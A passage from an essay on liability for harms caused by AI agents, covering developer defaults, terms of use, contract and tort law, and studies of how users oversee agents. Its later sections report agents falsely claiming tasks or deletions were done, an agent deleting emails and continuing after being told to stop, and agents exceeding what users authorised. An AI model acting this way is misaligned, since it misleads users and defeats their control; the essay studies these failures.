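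One way to divide the loss is to ask who could best have prevented the harm, which is part of Kolt's proposal for AI agents. In case B, the agent sent a payment reminder to a customer's employer and the customer lost a $5,000 contract. Suppose it would cost the developer $20,000 to make the agent write only to billing addresses, and 10,000 shops use it. The fix would cost $2 per shop, while an owner with 500 customers would need more than eight hours to check their records for work addresses at a minute each. On those figures the developer should bear most of the loss. But perhaps only the owner knows that this customer's boss opens all the post, and if owners never had to pay, they would have little reason to act on such knowledge.

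An economic model in *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) supports putting some of the cost on developers. Zhang and Xu consider who should decide whether an agent may operate a user's account on a platform. If platforms can refuse any agent, users and developers invest too little in making agents useful. If users can send in any agent, developers invest too little in safety, because other people bear part of the harm. Zhang and Xu propose requiring platforms to admit agents that meet set standards for security and accountability, and letting them refuse the rest. A user's acceptance does not correct the developer's incentive, because that part of the harm falls on people other than the user.

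### Leaving a default alone

Suppose one shop owner types in an instruction to write to every address on file after 14 days, while another reads the same rule among the published defaults and leaves it on. Both agents send the same letter to the same employer.

The second owner seems as responsible as the first, even though the rule was someone else's idea, because both knew the rule and could have changed it with equal ease. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) would probably treat them alike. Their paper, *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describes a research leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour, too many to check. They say she should therefore set out beforehand which rules it must follow, which values it should respect and when it must ask her, then inspect the results and revise her instructions. They think she is answerable for what it does even if she wasn't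 at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. So others may ask her for an explanation, but that doesn't mean she deserves blame.

The difference between the two owners lies in what their developers did. The first owner's developer supplied software that carried out an instruction. The second owner's developer also proposed the rule, probably knowing that many owners would leave it on, so it has to explain why it thought the rule suited every shop. Accepting a default therefore seems to leave the user about as answerable as choosing the same rule would, and to make the developer more answerable.

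Acceptance might also make someone responsible who otherwise wouldn't be. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* discusses whether people can take responsibility for harm done by AI simply by saying that they do. An owner who clicks "I accept" might be doing that, which would help if nobody else could be held responsible. But if a friend offers to pay for a window you broke, your neighbour can now ask either of you for the money, and you're still the one who broke it. By the same reasoning, an owner who volunteers to answer for the agent doesn't release the developer from responsibility.

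### What the stranger can say

The customer in case B accepted nothing, so the remaining question is whether the owner's choice gives the developer an excuse that the customer should respect. Burgess comes close to saying yes. Burgess holds that once users have agreed to a service, responsibility for using it safely passes to them, and serious bugs are the only thing for which the provider can't avoid responsibility. The reminder rule worked as designed, so on this account the developer would owe the customer nothing. Burgess also makes the agent responsible for cleaning up any mess involving third parties, but an agent has no money of its own to pay for the cleanup.

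The menu argument doesn't support this conclusion, because it makes users responsible for the risks they take themselves. Clatterbuck and colleagues treat developers' duties to everyone else separately. They quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks exposing people to a risk is acceptable only if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. For example, drivers endanger pedestrians but are usually pedestrians too. The customer may gain a little if the shop runs more cheaply, but gains nothing from a letter to an employer.

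Buchak's rule is also more persuasive here than in case A. The objection to it was that caution can deprive people of gains they would have wanted, but here it would not have deprived the customer of any. Neither the owner nor the developer knew how much the customer would mind an employer hearing about the debt. They should have assumed it mattered a great deal and written to the billing address.

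The developer would have a good excuse if it had made the billing address the default and the owner had changed that setting. An owner who switched the agent to every address on file would have made the decision that caused the customer to lose the contract, and the developer would have to explain only why it offered that option. That might be easy, since some shops have customers who move often and leave several addresses. A developer that let shops publish the names of people who owed them money would find that option much harder to justify, even if every owner who used it had read a full description.

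## What agreeing to terms of use changes, and for whom

The owner of a repair shop rarely accepts an agent's defaults one by one, but does accept the developer's terms of use, which usually make the user responsible for whatever the agent does. If informed acceptance makes an agent's acts the user's own, agreeing to these terms should be the clearest example. On the other views, the contract settles much less, because the developer is responsible for the agent's design, or the user for the agent's wrongs, whatever they agreed.

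### Whom an agreement binds

A contract binds the people who made it. In a contract with the developer, the owner can give up their own claims, such as the right to sue over a part that doesn't fit. The owner can also promise to cover what the developer has to pay to somebody else (an indemnity). In contracts with shops and banks, the owner can agree to treat the agent's purchases as their own.

If an agent publishes a customer's records, the developer can't defeat the customer's claim by pointing out that the owner accepted its terms. Similarly, a landlord and a tenant can agree that the tenant will pay if a loose roof tile hurts somebody, but an injured passer-by can still sue the landlord if the landlord would have been liable without the agreement. The agreement matters only afterwards, when the landlord asks the tenant for the money.

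The customer can't normally rely on the agreement either. American courts let outsiders enforce a contract only if the parties meant to benefit them. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), for example, name the company's suppliers as intended beneficiaries of the limits on its liability, but not people an agent might harm. So even if the owner has agreed to be responsible for everything the agent does, the customer still needs another ground for a claim against the shop, such as carelessness.

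The customer does have a contract with the shop for the repair. If the shop added a clause about its AI agent to its own terms, the customer would have agreed to that clause, although a court could refuse to enforce it for the same reasons it could refuse to enforce a developer's clause.

### Knowingly accepting a danger

Under the rule of assumption of risk, people who knowingly accept a danger may lose the right to sue over it. In *Murphy v. Steeplechase Amusement Co.* (1929), a man sued after breaking his kneecap on the Flopper, a Coney Island ride with a moving belt that made people fall over. Writing for New York's highest court, Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the man had accepted the risk of falling, which was obvious to anyone watching. Cardozo added that the case would have been different if the dangers had been hidden, or so serious that riders could reasonably assume somebody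 had taken precautions.

The rule therefore requires that a person know of the particular danger and freely choose to face it. In case A, the owner knew that the agent might pay up to 15% more for a substitute, and accepted that risk as plainly as Murphy accepted the risk of a fall. It's less clear that they accepted the risk of a part that didn't fit. Case C, where the agent published the customer list, is closer to Cardozo's exception. Even if a developer warns that its models sometimes break their policies, an owner who also reads that the agent never shares customer data can reasonably suppose that the developer has guarded against a leak.

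People sometimes accept a risk by signing a release, or courts infer acceptance from what they did, as with Murphy. Many American states, including Florida, now treat inferred acceptance as part of the injured person's fault instead of letting it defeat the claim outright. Signed releases usually have more force, but in 2007 the Supreme Court of California held that a release a mother had signed for a city's summer camp could not excuse gross negligence, meaning an extreme lack of care.

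British law is more protective of consumers. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a person does not voluntarily accept a risk merely by agreeing to, or knowing about, a term that excludes a business's liability for negligence. A consumer who has read that an agent's maker accepts no responsibility may still not know what the agent might do.

The defence also works only against the person who accepted the risk, so nothing George McGee, the driver in the Tesla case, had accepted could have defeated his victims' claims.

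### The current terms

Anthropic makes users outside Europe responsible for "all Actions", meaning anything its software does on their behalf. They also agree that these actions may contain errors or not turn out as they intended. If someone else makes a claim against Anthropic because of how these users used the service, the users have to indemnify the company and pay its reasonable legal fees.

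The version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for consumers in the European Economic Area and Switzerland uses the same words to make them responsible for actions, but contains no such indemnity. It also leaves Anthropic liable for death or injury caused by its negligence and preserves consumers' legal right to a service that is fit for purpose. European users know no more about the software than other users, so consumer law probably explains the difference better than anything they have accepted.

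OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for what its agents do and for the content they share. Users must also provide suitable oversight, which includes setting limits and reviewing the agent's actions and messages. If a purchase goes wrong, they must raise it promptly with their bank or payment provider. That may not help a JPMorgan Chase customer, because the bank's *Terms of use* make anyone who uses an AI agent on its systems responsible for the agent's errors, even if it misinterprets their instructions or "exceeds the authority you gave it".

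That goes further than the law on human agents, which generally binds a principal to an unauthorised purchase only if the seller had good reason to think the agent had authority, or if the principal later approved it. The *Terms & Conditions* (2026) of Target, the American retail chain, are closer to that rule. Target lets customers connect approved agents to their accounts and treats what an agent does within the permissions a customer has granted as authorised by that customer. Customers must review the agent's activity and promptly report anything outside those permissions. Target then decides disputes based on the permissions in force at the time, other evidence of authorisation and the applicable law.

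The social network X has also changed its terms recently. Under its *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026), users are responsible from 9 October for features that "perform autonomous actions on your behalf", and anyone who keeps using the service agrees to this. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, made a larger change after Meta bought it in March. In *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*, Shapiro (2026) reports that the old rules made agents responsible for what they posted and expected their owners to monitor them. The new terms make users "solely responsible" for their agents' actions and omissions.

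Loyal Agents, a project that wants agent providers to accept duties of loyalty to their users, compared the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. All four left users with the risk of relying on the software, and none accepted a duty of loyalty. The terms for Gemini were Google's general terms for its services, dated 22 May 2024, which make users responsible for their accounts and limit claims against Google to $200 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater.

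| Terms | Date | What the user answers for | Acts the user did not want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, outside Europe | 8 October 2025 | All actions, and outsiders' claims against the company | Included |
| Anthropic, EEA and Switzerland | 8 October 2025 | All actions | Included, but consumers keep their rights over faulty services |
| OpenAI | 13 November 2026 | Actions, shared content and payments | No exception for them |
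| Moltbook, according to Shapiro | March 2026 | All actions and omissions | Included |
| Target | 22 March 2026 | Acts within approved permissions | Open to dispute if outside the permissions |
| JPMorgan Chase | Undated | The agent's actions and errors | Included, even beyond its authority |

None of these terms describes a specific default. Anthropic gives only broad examples of actions, such as manipulating software and processing data. Target comes closest by listing what a customer may allow an agent to do, including placing orders and starting returns. But no user would learn from any of these terms that an agent buys substitutes costing up to 15% more or writes to every address on file.

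Developers put that kind of information in other documents, if they publish it at all. A user can therefore agree to be responsible for all of an agent's actions without knowing any of its defaults, and the clause is worded the same for a user who has studied them. Terms of use make users responsible for more than informed acceptance does, while requiring less of them.

### When an agent's purchase binds its user

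In the United States, a user may have to pay for an agent's purchase even without such a clause. The main law is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute that every state except New York has adopted. It defines an "electronic agent" broadly enough to cover most software that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, such agents can form a contract even if no human knew what the agents were doing. *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025), an analysis by the American law firm Proskauer, concludes that responsibility under the Act seems to fall by default on users, who most directly set the agent to work.

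Its official commentary explains that the necessary intention comes from "the programming and use of the machine". Proskauer points out that this assumes the machine's programmer and user want much the same thing. With an AI agent they are usually different people, and a developer could take payment from a shop to make its agent favour that shop. Proskauer doubts that a small conflict of interest would let users escape a purchase, but thinks a larger one might be harder for courts to deal with.

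Section 10 of the Act also lets an individual undo an automated transaction that resulted from an error if the other side's electronic agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They have to notify the other side promptly, return what they received and not have benefited from it. A contract can't remove this right. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, therefore argue that a company offering a shopping agent should let customers review each purchase, even if its terms make them responsible for mistakes. They add that a customer who could have corrected an error and didn't has arguably adopted the purchase. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* likewise expects companies to rely on confirmation prompts and spending limits, because disclaimers can't override the rule.

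But section 10 covers an error that an individual makes when dealing with somebody else's electronic agent. If a shopping assistant takes a customer's order and buys 100 mugs instead of one, it isn't obvious that the customer made the error. And if the assistant is the customer's own tool, the seller's checkout page has to offer the chance to correct mistakes. Most checkout pages have a review step, which the assistant will have clicked through. The right is probably more useful to someone who mistypes an order than to someone whose assistant misunderstood it. It also belongs to individuals, so a shop that is a company may not have it.

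Otherwise, users have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. Stern and Greenwood give the example of an agent that books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer going to a conference in Paris, Texas. American courts may let her cancel if the mistake concerned a basic assumption and seriously harmed her, provided she did not bear the risk of it. The other side must also have had reason to know of it, or enforcing the contract must be grossly unfair. Stern and Greenwood ask whether agents are so well known for failing to follow instructions that customers bear the risk just by using them. Informed acceptance could matter a great deal here, because people generally bear the risk of a mistake if they knew their information was limited and went ahead anyway. A customer who had read that the agent often confuses places with the same name would have a weaker case for cancelling than one who hadn't.

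In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency platform let B2C2's trading program sell Ether to other users at about 250 times the market price. The platform's operator, Quoine, reversed the trades, although its terms made completed trades irreversible. Singapore's Court of Appeal held that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2. The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known, and decided that the other users' mistake did not make the trades void because he had not written the program to exploit a mistake.

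The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in 2024, has no force until a country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed on another method, it attributes an automated system's acts to the person who uses the system to perform them. But the other party can't rely on an act that the user could not reasonably have expected if the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. Under that rule, traders might find it hard to keep the profits of a sale at 250 times the market price.

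In one of Proskauer's examples of how the rule might apply, a user asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food and the agent orders 101 two-packs. A small pet shop that normally sells a box or two at a time ought to wonder whether an order for 202 boxes is a mistake, so it probably couldn't insist on payment. A wholesaler would have no reason to wonder, so the user would have to pay. Disclosure weakens the user's position here too, because a user who has read that an agent will pay 15% extra for a substitute can't call the extra charge unexpected.

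American federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, but use by someone with actual, implied or apparent authority doesn't count as unauthorised. Chase's card agreement makes cardholders responsible for use by anyone they permit to use the account. A bank will argue that somebody who gives an agent a card number has permitted whatever it buys. The cardholder will reply that permission to buy one pair of shoes is not permission to buy ten. The bank's argument seems stronger unless the seller could see that the agent was exceeding its limits.

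### Clauses that courts won't enforce

A user who has agreed to a clause isn't necessarily bound by it. Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a term that a consumer had no chance to negotiate does not bind them if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the two sides' rights and duties to the consumer's detriment. Britain applies almost the same test under the Consumer Rights Act and also prevents businesses from excluding liability for death or injury caused by their negligence.

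In *Aziz* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice suggested asking whether the business could reasonably assume that the consumer would have agreed to the term in individual negotiations. This test is a good way to divide a clause about "all actions". A consumer with a lawyer would probably agree to pay for purchases within a limit they had set. They might agree to answer for a default they had seen and could easily change. It's hard to imagine them agreeing to pay when the agent does the opposite of what its developer published, since only the developer can prevent that. A court that followed this reasoning could enforce the clause for instructions and clearly disclosed defaults, but not for malfunctions.

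American courts can refuse to enforce a contract that is unconscionable. The best-known case, *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co.* (1965), concerned a woman who had bought household goods on instalments from one shop over five years. Under a complicated clause, she did not fully own any of them until she had paid for everything, so when she fell behind on a stereo, the shop tried to take back the other goods too. The federal appeals court said that unconscionability generally involves one side having no meaningful choice, together with terms that unreasonably favour the other. It sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the contract was unconscionable.

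Many states still look for both elements. Disclosing an agent's defaults clearly helps a developer with the first, because the user can't claim surprise, but it doesn't make harsh terms milder. Even a user who reads everything may have no meaningful choice if every competing agent has a similar clause, as the consumer terms in Loyal Agents' comparison suggest.

California also doesn't let people contract out of responsibility for their own fraud, wilful injuries or violations of the law. In the EU, a maker can't contract out of liability to people injured by its defective products. Anthropic appears to expect such limits, since it excludes liability only as far as the law allows and tells users outside Europe that some disclaimers may not apply to them.

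### What business customers can bargain for

The EU directive and most of the British protections apply only to consumers, so the repair shop would have to rely on the weaker rules for businesses. In Britain, a company that excludes liability for negligence in a contract with another business generally has to show that the clause is reasonable, and courts consider how much bargaining power each side had. German courts can review standard terms between businesses for unfairness. American courts can hold a contract between businesses unconscionable but seldom do.

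Large businesses are better off because they can negotiate. Stern and Greenwood found that many language model developers require companies that build agents on their models to give one-way indemnities, with no cap on some claims, while others offer more balanced terms. OpenAI promises to indemnify customers of its programming interface and enterprise products against third-party claims that the output infringes intellectual property. The promise doesn't apply if the customer knew, or should have known, that the output was likely to infringe, or had disabled or ignored relevant safety features. A customer's knowledge therefore moves the risk back to them, but only for that output. The promise would not help a shop whose agent had written an indiscreet letter, because it covers intellectual property claims.

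PromptArmor's *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'* compares terms for business software. PromptArmor sells alerts about changes to such terms. Docker, which makes developer tools, disclaims liability for anything an AI agent does, foreseeable or not, and makes customers indemnify it against other people's claims. Splunk, which sells data analysis software, appears to accept liability for defects in its AI features and for its own gross negligence. Its customers have to cover claims resulting from misuse, bad configuration or failure to supervise.

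Splunk's division seems fairer because each side bears the risks it can best control. It would also make published defaults more useful, since a customer could call it a defect when an agent breaks its published policy. If the agent follows a default the customer should have changed, the problem looks more like bad configuration. However, a repair shop with two employees is probably too small to negotiate such a clause, and it doesn't get a consumer's protection.

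### The three losses in money

Suppose the shop pays its developer $20 a month under terms like Anthropic's for users outside Europe. Those terms exclude liability for almost all losses and cap any remaining liability at the greater of $100 or the last six months' fees, which is $120 for this shop.

In case A, the owner pays the seller $460 for the substitute part and can try to return it. If the seller refuses, the owner probably can't cancel the purchase, because the seller had no reason to suspect a mistake and the owner had read that the agent would buy substitutes. Even if the owner persuades a court that the developer should have made the agent check the fit, the owner can recover at most $120 and is left $340 out of pocket. If the shop had paid $100 a month, the cap would be $600 and the owner could in principle recover everything. The most the owner can recover from the developer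 therefore depends on the subscription price, not on how badly the developer performed.

In case B, the agent writes to a customer's employer and the customer loses a $5,000 contract. Suppose a court finds that the letter was a legal wrong and divides the fault as the Florida jury did, so that the shop owes the customer $3,350 and the developer owes $1,650. Suppose the developer also spends $6,000 on lawyers. If the owner's indemnity covers the developer's share and legal fees, the shop pays $3,350 + $1,650 + $6,000 = $11,000. The customer still receives $5,000, but the shop pays more than three times what it would have paid without the agreement.

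The owner could contest that bill. Many American courts assume that an indemnity does not cover a company's own carelessness unless the wording makes this clear, and Anthropic's indemnity doesn't mention Anthropic's own negligence. In case B, the developer's $1,650 share comes from its careless choice of default, so a court might well leave it with the developer. The owner's knowledge of the default would not obviously change this, since the question is what the contract covers.

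In Case C, the most expensive, the customer has lost $20,000 and the shop may not be able to pay. Suppose a court finds the shop and the developer equally at fault, and the shop has only $8,000. In some American states, the customer could collect the whole $20,000 from the developer, which could then ask the shop for its half. In others, such as Florida, each owes the customer only its own $10,000.

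| Rule | Customer receives | Shop pays | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate shares, no indemnity | $18,000 | $8,000 | $10,000 |
| Separate shares, full indemnity | $14,000 | $8,000 | $6,000 |
| Whole loss from either, no indemnity | $20,000 | $8,000 | $12,000 |
| Whole loss from either, full indemnity | $20,000 | $8,000 | $12,000 |

If the customer can collect everything from the developer, the indemnity gives the developer nothing extra, because the developer could already ask the shop for $10,000 without it, and the shop has only $8,000. An indemnity from a small user is worth no more than the user's savings and insurance, so developers with many small users can't rely on their indemnities to pay for a large leak.

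Where each side owes only its own share, the indemnity does help the developer, at the customer's expense. The customer and the developer each have a $10,000 claim against a shop with $8,000. If the claims rank equally, each gets $4,000. A promise between the two parties that wronged the customer then reduces the customer's total from $18,000 to $14,000. American bankruptcy law puts the injured person first when a company that shares the bankrupt's debt asks for its money back. But if the shop and the developer owe separate shares, they don't obviously share a debt, and the customer might have to argue the point in court.

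## Whether users know and can stop what their agents do

In the example so far, the owner of the repair shop has read the agent's published defaults, understood them and chosen to leave them on. The view that the user is responsible depends on real users doing something similar. They have to know roughly what the agent will do and be able to stop it, and the agent has to behave as its developer described. Many researchers tested these conditions in 2025 and 2026. Most of their evidence concerns programmers, who use agents more than anyone else and probably understand them better than a shop owner would.

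### Who reads the terms

Very few people read what they agree to online. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, followed about 48,000 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in a thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those left too soon to have read more than a small part.

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 students to join a social network invented for the study. Its privacy policy would have taken about half an hour to read, but 74% of the students skipped it and the rest spent an average of 73 seconds on it. The terms of service included a clause requiring users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Almost nobody noticed the clause, and 93% agreed to the terms.

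These results are strong evidence that a developer's clause about "all actions" doesn't record informed acceptance, but weaker evidence against the idea that users accept defaults. A list of three rules takes a minute to read, so an owner who ignores it has much less of an excuse than a student who clicks past pages of legal text. People also have a sensible reason to skip terms of use, since they can't change them, whereas a default they can change is worth reading.

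### What users think their agents do

People can also learn about an agent by using it. Participants in the usability study *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) had never used an agent before. The products gave them few clues about how the agents would behave, so they worked it out from the results. Some typed only the first step of a task, expecting to add the next one later, and the agent treated that step as the whole job. Others hesitated to type anything, in case the agent did far more than they wanted.

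Experienced users are more confident, though not always with good reason. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood how their agent behaved, but 63% doubted some of what it claimed to be doing. At least 41 respondents must therefore have said both.

The interviews help explain this. People understood what they could see, such as changed files and logs. They were much less sure how the agent chose its next step or what happened to their data. One person approved a request expecting one thing, and the agent did another. George McGee, the driver in the Tesla case, had a similar problem. He knew he was in charge but was wrong about what the car would do.

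A user who doubts the agent's reports but keeps using it has still accepted at least the risk of surprises. Asked about permissions, 62% of practitioners in the survey said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 59% said the same about email and other personal information. This is good evidence for holding the user responsible, because it shows that people who can't see inside an agent can still decide what to keep away from it. The argument is weaker when the task requires the data, as chasing invoices does, because the user must then accept the risk or do without the agent.

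### A test driver in Arizona

Knowing what a machine does is of limited use to someone who can't stop it in time. On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was paying Rafaela Vasquez, who was in the driver's seat, to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. It predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait a second before braking hard, to avoid stopping for false alarms. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her. The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking. Uber disabled this whenever its software was driving,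 but Vasquez thought it was on.

Vasquez had been streaming a television show on her phone. The Board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, but it also criticised Uber for assessing the risks badly, supervising its test drivers poorly and doing too little to keep them alert. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for charging the company. A grand jury charged Vasquez, the only person to face charges, with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

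Vasquez only partly fits what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. She could have prevented the crash by paying attention throughout the trip. Tempe police concluded that a driver who was watching could have stopped in time, and nobody had forced her to look at her phone. But she could not have prevented it by responding to the alert, which left her a fifth of a second, while federal guidance allows pilots who are about to land a full second.

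### Why people stop watching

People find it hard to pay that kind of attention for long. Psychologists use the term "automation complacency" for the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system watched the engine gauges. The volunteers caught about four in five of the system's failures when its reliability varied, but only about a third when its reliability stayed constant. They did well at spotting the failures when watching the gauges was their only task.

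In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not cure it. This is a problem for anyone who expects users to supervise their agents, because people buy agents to free up time for other things. The owner of the repair shop fixes cars while the agent writes letters, and the volunteers did worst in that kind of situation. Months of good behavior by the agent make supervision harder, because the owner then has less reason to check.

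These findings do not excuse everyone who uses an agent. They weaken the argument that the owner could have stopped a particular letter, but not the argument that the owner could have written the letters by hand, just as Baker could have kept his own foot on the accelerator. An owner who knows they won't check the agent's work also has good reason to choose cautious settings before starting.

### Clicking "approve"

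Many agents ask for permission before they act, which gives users a chance to stop them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of these requests. That alone doesn't prove that they are careless, since most of the requests are probably harmless. They are choosier about plans, rejecting 39% of those that the agent presents before starting work.

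In a more worrying experiment described in the same article, a research firm gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was arguing for replacing manual approval with its reviewer. But Salerno and colleagues, who had no such interest, found much the same attitude. Fewer than half of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they read requests carefully, a fifth approved them by default, and a third had become less careful over time.

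In August, Anthropic made the automated reviewer the default for new sessions on most of its paid plans, except where the user had already chosen another setting. If its figures are right, most users are safer as a result. But the default changed for users who had left the old one alone, without their doing anything. Anthropic shows these users a notice, and they can switch back. Without such a notice, a developer could hardly claim that a user who accepted one rule in July had accepted its replacement in August.

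The strongest evidence for holding users responsible comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent work without any approvals in about 20% of them, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic thinks they had stopped checking each step and instead stepped in when something went wrong. If so, people do learn how a system works and find a sensible way to supervise it.

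There are two reasons for caution. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, so the experienced group probably contains more people whom it suited. Programmers can also usually undo a bad change. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible, and gave sending an email to a customer as an example. The repair shop's agent routinely emails customers, and the owner can't undo an email by interrupting the agent after it is sent.

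### Users who don't write software

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who, like the owner of the repair shop, worked outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

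One group had to approve every action and let through 40% of the seven. For a second group, an AI model handled some harmless actions by itself but asked about all of the seven, and this group approved 46%. A third group first wrote general rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing things, deleting things and reading private information. This is the closest the experiments come to an owner who reads a list of defaults and changes the ones they dislike, so one might expect it to give the best protection.

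In Yan's study, participants who set rules for their agent chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked about 40% of unrequested actions, compared with 60% for the group that was asked to approve each action. Yan found no reliable difference between the groups in how much control people felt they had.

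Not every approval was a mistake. All 31 people in the third group who were asked about a call to the airport to confirm the flight approved it, and they may well have been glad that the assistant suggested it. Someone who approves an action after reading a plain description of it has accepted that action far more clearly than someone who agreed to a clause covering all actions. In that respect, the experiment supports the view that the user is responsible.

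But the approval rate also depended on how the product asked. People in the third group approved reading private messages 74% of the time, compared with 35% in the first group. Part of the gap exists because the people most opposed had already chosen "never" and saw no request. Counting everyone in the third group, including those whose rules allowed it automatically, the assistant read the messages for 19 of 35 people, or 54%. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to the third group, so assignment wasn't fully random. Even so, the developer's design of the questions seems to affect how much users agree to.

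Some products never ask users a useful question about what the agent may do. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compares five commercial agents as they stood in May and June. Several relied on frequent requests, but the researchers found no way to set permission rules for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode. They concluded that companies were reducing users' actual control while appearing to preserve it. Users' instructions can also fail. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages from her inbox and continued after she told it to stop. Under the argument from voluntary delegation, the only further precaution she could have taken was not to use the agent.

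### After the agent has acted

If users often can't stop an action, it matters whether they can find out about it and undo it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies the ways people lose control of agents, points out that an agent may hand back control only after a consequential action has begun or finished. By then, several later steps may depend on the first mistake.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public documents to see how much they reveal about whether users know what their agents do and can stop it. The documents were 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. For each, they noted which safeguards it clearly described.

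| Feature | Documents that clearly described it, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| Which tools the agent can use | 40 |
| Records of what the agent did | 37 |
| A check placed before a consequential action | 6 |
| A way to undo or repair an action | 2 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 |

The one document that described a way to challenge an action was about AI decisions in general, not agents. These numbers are weak evidence of how common such safeguards are in products, because most of the documents were research papers whose writers had no reason to discuss complaints. One person did most of the coding, and Shi and DiFranzo report no check by a second person. They also chose documents with unusual amounts of technical detail, so outsiders probably know even less about a typical agent.

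The table's first two rows help the owner and the developer more than the customer in case B, who lost a contract after the agent wrote to their employer. The developer may have a complete record of the letter, but the customer can't see that record and may not know that an agent sent the letter. Shi and DiFranzo object that good records can make an agent look accountable when the people it harms can't use those records.

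Even an agent's owner may not be able to rely on its reports. In the two-week trial described in *Agents of Chaos*, 20 researchers tried to get agents with email accounts and file access to misbehave. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when it hadn't. One agent said it had deleted confidential information that was still accessible. An owner who checked that agent's summary every evening would still have believed the information was gone.

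### Do agents follow their published defaults?

Reading a default helps a user predict what an agent will do only if the agent usually follows it. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models against the company's published rules, using 596 short conversations that covered every part of the rules concerning text. GPT-4o, an older model, complied in 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89%, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, since they did not weight the conversations by importance or by how often such situations arise. The conversations were also simple, everyday ones, and none tested a model acting as an agent.

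Outsiders had found similar gaps six months earlier. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested models from three companies against the companies' own rules, with each company's model as the judge. Anthropic's model complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. The companies have since replaced these models, and the rules for Google came from an earlier research chatbot called Sparrow, so its low score is not surprising. Some of the responses marked as failures were harmless or even good. For example, judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR in an emergency, because OpenAI's text, read literally, called for a disclaimer and generic advice.

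An agent that acts often can break a rule many times even if it almost always follows it. If the repair shop's agent sends 200 letters a week and follows a privacy rule 99.9% of the time, it will break the rule about ten times a year. An owner who knew that figure could decide whether to accept it, but Guo and Wolfe's scores don't include it, because they average over many rules.

Tests of agents at work have mostly measured whether an agent keeps within what its user authorised, which is slightly different from whether the user knows what it is doing and can stop it. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a benchmark of 500 scenarios, covers ordinary programming jobs in which nobody is trying to trick the software. In one scenario, three of the four products tested destroyed an old settings file although the task didn't call for it. *OverAct* (2026) tested seven models and found that they commonly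 read more data than a request needed, and did so much more when the request was vague. That finding slightly supports those who blame the user, since anyone can write a more precise request, although no request can cover everything.

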